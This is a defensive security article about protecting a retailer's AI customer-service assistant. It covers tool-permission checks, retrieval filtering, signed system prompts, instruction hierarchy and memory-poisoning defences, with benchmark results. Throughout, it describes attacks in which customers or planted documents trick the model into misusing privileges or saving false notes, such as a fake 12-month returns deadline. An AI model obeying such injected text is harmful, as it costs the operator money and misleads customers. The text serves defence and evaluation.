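The retailer starts by moving the database password from the system prompt to the program that looks up orders. The model now only writes a request to look up an order. The program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, supplies the password and returns the result. A customer who extracts the whole context won't find the password, but an intruder on the server could still steal it.

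The program has to take the customer's identity from her login, because she could persuade the model to supply someone else's name. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) calls this weakness a "confused deputy". The agent has more privileges than the user, and she tricks it into using them for her.

The refund software gets similar checks. With an example cap of $400 a month, it pays without an employee's approval only if

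amount ≤ $200, refunds this month + amount ≤ $400, and days since delivery ≤ 30

A customer who keeps making false claims for $195 now gets two refunds, and the third request goes to an employee. The date check also limits the harm from the false 12-month deadline. The assistant may still promise a refund in the eleventh month, but the software won't pay it, which annoys the customer but prevents a loss to the retailer. A dishonest customer can still make two claims a month or open another account.

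OWASP's AI Exchange recommends controls that work independently of the model's reasoning, so that tricking the model doesn't give access to a forbidden tool. It acknowledges that these controls may be hard to add to an application that has managed access only through prompts. They also cover only what software can check. A rule about refunds doesn't stop the assistant from sending customers to a fraudulent website. An agent can also combine permitted tools harmfully, for example by fetching sensitive data with one and putting it in an answer.

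### Retrieval limited to the current user

The retailer records which groups may read the original document for each passage in the vector store. The application takes the customer's groups from her login and searches only the passages those groups may read. The fraud team's guide is therefore never ranked, even if it closely matches her question. The retailer must update these records when employees change teams.

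The filter doesn't protect against an intruder who copies the store. For that case, OWASP recommends access control, encryption and short retention. Encryption protects a stolen disk or backup, but the application has to decrypt the passages to use them, so encryption doesn't stop leaks through answers. Because attackers can turn embeddings back into text, OWASP also recommends that companies protect backups of the vector store as strictly as the source documents. They should treat sending embeddings to an outside service as sending the text itself.

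Read permissions don't stop planted passages, since every customer is allowed to read a merchant's product page. The retailer also has to control who can write the documents that answer each kind of question. If the application searches only the legal department's documents for questions about returns, a merchant's page can't supply the return deadline. The answer can still be wrong if the legal department makes a mistake or the application doesn't recognise that a question is about returns.

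### Changes to the system prompt

The application must read the system prompt for every request but never needs to change it. The retailer therefore gives the application's database login read-only access to the prompt and lets only a separate release tool write to it. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the code that saves customer notes can then no longer raise the refund limit in the prompt.

The release tool accepts a new prompt only after a second employee has approved it, like the review xAI promised after the edits to Grok. It keeps every version with the editor's name and the date. If somebody raises the limit to $2,000, the retailer can restore the old prompt and identify which conversations used the altered one. Review stops a careless or hostile employee acting alone, unless the reviewer overlooks the bad line, but it doesn't stop two employees who cooperate.

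An integrity check covers the case in which somebody bypasses the release tool. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. The application compares the stored prompt *P′* with the approved prompt *P* and accepts it only if

hash(P′) = hash(P)

An application can check a system prompt against a stored fingerprint, but an intruder who can replace both defeats this check. A digital signature is safer. The release tool signs the fingerprint with a private key that only it holds, and the application verifies the signature with a public key that can't create new ones. An intruder who changes $200 to $2,000 in the stored prompt can't produce a valid signature for it. They might restore an older prompt with its valid signature, so the application should also check the version number. An intruder who controls the application itself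 can remove these checks.

### What an integrity check can't detect

A valid checksum or signature shows only that a text hasn't changed since somebody approved it, not that it was true or harmless at the time. If a reviewer approves a prompt whose worked examples contain faulty reasoning, the signature will still be valid. A reviewer may also approve a coding agent's rule file without seeing the invisible instructions in it, unless the review software displays hidden characters.

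This limit matters even more for agent memory, because agents save most notes without anyone's approval. If the application signed the note about the 12-month returns deadline when saving it on Monday, the signature would still be valid on Thursday. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, guarantees only that an agent reads back what it wrote. Such a check detects an intruder's edits to notes in the database, but not a false note that a customer got the assistant to write.

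### Instruction hierarchy

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following because the hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. For example, if the operator asks for neutral advice in the system prompt and a merchant's page contains an instruction to recommend the merchant's headphones, the assistant should stay neutral.

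Some developers train models to ignore instructions embedded in data. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for this kind of training, includes text written to look like a system instruction, with a very high stated priority and a request for a secret PIN. Anybody can type a priority number, so the model has to learn to judge an instruction by its actual source. Other developers change how the model represents its input to mark which part of the context each piece came from.

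As with role markers, the model has only a learned tendency to follow this ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary brittle, citing three evaluations of proprietary models from 2024 and 2025. The memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues show newer signs of the same weakness, since instructions in documents got all six models to save false memories. These tests aren't pure tests of hierarchy, because saving a useful fact doesn't necessarily conflict with the operator's instructions.

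Some tests of instruction hierarchy may not predict how agents behave in real use. *IH-Benchmark* notes that IHEval, an earlier test that includes tool results, gave models prepared tool calls and outputs instead of having them choose and run tools in an environment their actions could change.

Even a perfect hierarchy wouldn't stop the false returns deadline, because the deadline isn't an instruction. It conflicts with the system prompt only if the prompt states the real deadline. A strong hierarchy would also make an altered system prompt more effective, since the model would follow it over a user's objections. The developer can undermine the hierarchy too, as HERMES does by loading saved notes into the system prompt, which gives the notes the operator's authority.

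An application can help the model by marking untrusted content. It puts labels around each retrieved passage, removes any imitation labels from the passage, and tells the model to treat the text between the real ones as information. Dash and colleagues put labels around hostile text in MPBench, but false notes still got into memory. Their results don't show how the agents would have done without the labels.

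### Checking notes before saving and before use

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, from July 2026, tests AM-Sentry, a defence that checks notes before an agent saves them and again before it uses them. The researchers sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, each running on four models. Without a defence, the agents saved the hostile text in about 98% of cases, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

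Under AM-Sentry's strictest saving policy, a judge model gives each proposed note seven scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer or more useful. If the score for potential harm is below 0.6, the software rejects the note. Otherwise it calculates

F = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (contradiction + instruction + verifiability + justification) / 4

and rejects the note if *F* is below 0.4. A second judge can still reject the note if the hostile text seems to have manipulated the first.

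Suppose the judge scores the false returns deadline at 0.7 for potential harm, 1.0 for sensitivity and 0.3 for source, because it came from a customer. The last four scores are 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Then *F* is 0.39 + 0.30 = 0.69, and the note passes both thresholds. These invented scores illustrate how much the result depends on the judge, which has to detect that a wrong deadline could change what the assistant does and give the note a lower harm score.

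The strictest policy admitted an average of 15% of the hostile notes with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler policy, based only on whether a note would be useful, admitted about 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, presumably because a false note can look as useful as a true one.

Adding the second check, which screens retrieved notes, lowered the overall attack success rate to below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama. The reduction from 60% is large but inexact, because the 60% may count only cases where the agent had retrieved the hostile note.

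The researchers measured the loss of usefulness with questions and tasks based on a simulated working week. With A-MEM, one of the memory systems, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the overlap between answers and reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for most models. Llama's results fell with every policy because Llama blocked many legitimate notes. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent generally chose the right tool more often as the policies became stricter.

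This is a small drawback, but a simulated week may not include enough difficult cases. For example, a supplier's genuine change of address looks much like an attacker's false one, and blocking the genuine one could send a delivery to the wrong place. The researchers also chose the formula's weights by intuition and didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

AM-Sentry discards the notes it rejects. OWASP also allows for quarantine, in which the application keeps a doubtful note but doesn't retrieve it until somebody has checked it. This would save the supplier's genuine update, but an employee would have to spend time checking it. Quarantine doesn't help with a false note that no check flags as doubtful.

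### False notes that look ordinary

*When Agents Remember Too Much* also tested two prompt injection filters on its attack texts. DataFilter detected none of them. The other filter, which uses a GPT model to look for prompt injection, detected 85% of the texts written as commands but only 6% of those written as false facts or polite requests. Dash and colleagues likewise found that injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning.

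Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested false notes that contained no request. In one, the assistant tells a user that he has 15 Spotify playlists, when he has 20. Karunanidhi planted 360 such notes, three for each of 120 questions, in Aegis, a memory system developed by his company. They made up only 1.2% of the stored notes, but the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens every note before saving it, but it rejected none of the 360.

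The same screening worked reasonably well on ordinary injections:

| Filter | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless but suspicious-looking texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, fixed rules only | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
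| Aegis, rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's summary combines Aegis's best detection rate, 83.2%, with the false alarm rate of its fixed rules alone, 1.5%. The full system's false alarm rate was 3.5%. Claude Haiku on its own caught more injections of both kinds at the same false alarm rate.

Karunanidhi concludes that no filter can reliably recognise a false statement from its text alone, the same problem that planted documents pose. The retailer can check a note about returns against its real policy, but it has no records for checking most of what customers say about themselves.

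### Tests of OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

OWASP also offers free software for protecting agent memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, published in June 2026, describes the software, which checks everything an agent reads from or writes to memory. It looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and entries of unusual size. It then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each entry according to the operator's policy. It also checks fixed entries against SHA-256 fingerprints and saves snapshots so that the operator can restore an earlier state.

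In the published benchmark, Agent Memory Guard detected 37 of the 40 attacks and flagged none of the 15 harmless entries. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than its rules covered, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit. The median check took 59 microseconds, so speed shouldn't be a problem.

Fifteen harmless entries are too few to show much about lost usefulness. A program that wrongly flags one harmless entry in ten on average would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The benchmark also doesn't measure how well an agent works with the guard switched on.

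None of the four attack categories covers plain false statements, so the retailer can't infer from the 92.5% detection rate whether the guard would stop the 12-month deadline. The guard's project leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the current rules "a first layer". Because the rules are public, an attacker could write text to avoid them, for instance by encoding a password. Tests of such evasion were only planned when the article appeared.

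### Recording where a note came from

OWASP recommends recording the source, writer and time of every memory entry, along with the part of the memory it belongs to. It also recommends restricting which agents and sessions can read and write each part. If each customer has a separate part, a false deadline supplied by one customer can't reach another. It can still affect the customer who supplied it, and it can spread if the application later merges notes from several customers.

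The application can also use the source to rank notes. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, where a note's score depends mainly on its similarity to the question and on how much the system trusts its source. An untrusted note outranks a trusted one, other things being equal, if its advantage in similarity exceeds

(trust weight × difference in trust) / similarity weight

With the default settings, the threshold is 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false notes reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This was above the threshold, so the defence had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544. The table gives the share of correct answers.

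| Contents of the memory | No trust ranking | Default weights | Stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False notes are the only untrusted notes | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False notes and many harmless notes are untrusted | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| No false notes, but the genuine answers are untrusted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The 70% result makes the method look better than it is because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer, so excluding them only removed distractions. In the last test, the stronger weight excluded every note that contained the right answer. The assistant mostly said it didn't know, which is better than a false answer but still makes the memory useless.

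The last test matters for the retailer because all its customer notes come from what customers type. A strong penalty on untrusted sources could therefore shut out the facts the assistant is supposed to remember. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted notes can enter the context instead of lowering their scores, but he hasn't tested this.

The recorded source can also be misleading. After Thursday's refund, the assistant wrote a new note that supported the false deadline. If the application records only the assistant as the source, the note looks more trustworthy than the customer's original claim. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck, which concludes that an application has to set a note's origin when it first saves the note. The assistant's note should therefore keep the customer's lower level of trust.

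### Undoing a false note

OWASP recommends a log of all memory changes that nobody can edit afterwards. If the retailer discovers Monday's false deadline on Friday, it could restore Sunday's memory, but it would lose every genuine note since then. A more selective repair needs a record of which earlier notes the assistant had read before it wrote each new one:

| Note | Content | Earlier notes read | Repair |
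|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | 12 months to return headphones | None | Remove |
| 2 (Tuesday) | Customer prefers store credit | None | Keep |
| 3 (Thursday) | Refund granted after eleven months | 1 | Keep as a record of the payment, but don't use as policy |
| 4 (Friday) | Summary of returns and preferences | 2 and 3 | Quarantine and rewrite |

The Friday summary is hardest to repair because it mixes true and false information. The recovery tool for *memorywire* can delete planted entries, but it quarantines those entangled with trusted memories so a person can review them.

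Asking the agent to repair its own memory is much less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agents, memory systems and models. After an attack planted a false memory, they asked the agent in general terms to clean up its memory, without naming the false entry. The agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required genuine memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

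The success rate ranged from 21.2% for the HERMES agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 93.3% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. Both used A-MEM, so the choice of memory system alone doesn't determine whether a repair works. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination and used a judge model to grade most of the results. Its grades matched those of two human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences between combinations mean little.

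The retailer can use a log to identify the customers who received a false answer, but not to recover a refund or a leaked address. Customer notes can also leak from the log itself. OWASP's advice to keep data for a short time conflicts with its advice to keep a permanent log, so the retailer has to decide how far back it needs to be able to repair the assistant's memory.

### Standards and binding rules

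The OWASP AI Exchange's guidance is voluntary. So is the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, although it says that developers "shall" keep an audit trail covering the operation and lifecycle of prompts. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* explains that a business has to meet the required provisions only if it chooses to comply with the code.

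Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists logging changes to system prompts among the code's measures but doesn't separate requirements from recommendations. The European standard that grew out of the code is clearer. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

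| Measure | Who it applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail covering the lifecycle of prompts | Developers | Shall |
| Version control for AI assets | Developers, operators and those responsible for data | Shall |
| Only the permissions the system needs | Developers and operators | Shall |
| Log of system and user actions | Operators | Shall |
| Log of changes to system prompts | Developers | Should |
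| Ability to restore a known good state | Operators | Should |

The specific log of prompt changes is therefore only recommended, and sharing it with operators and users is optional. But an audit trail of a prompt's lifecycle would be of little use without its changes, so a developer who meets the requirement will probably keep such a log anyway. If the retailer built and runs the assistant, it would count as both developer and operator. The standard doesn't mention agent memory or vector stores by name, so the retailer has to apply the general rules on assets and data to them.

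ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. That deadline didn't oblige companies to comply. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. A customer could still require compliance in a contract. The GDPR requires every company it covers to report personal data breaches, whichever security standard the company has chosen.
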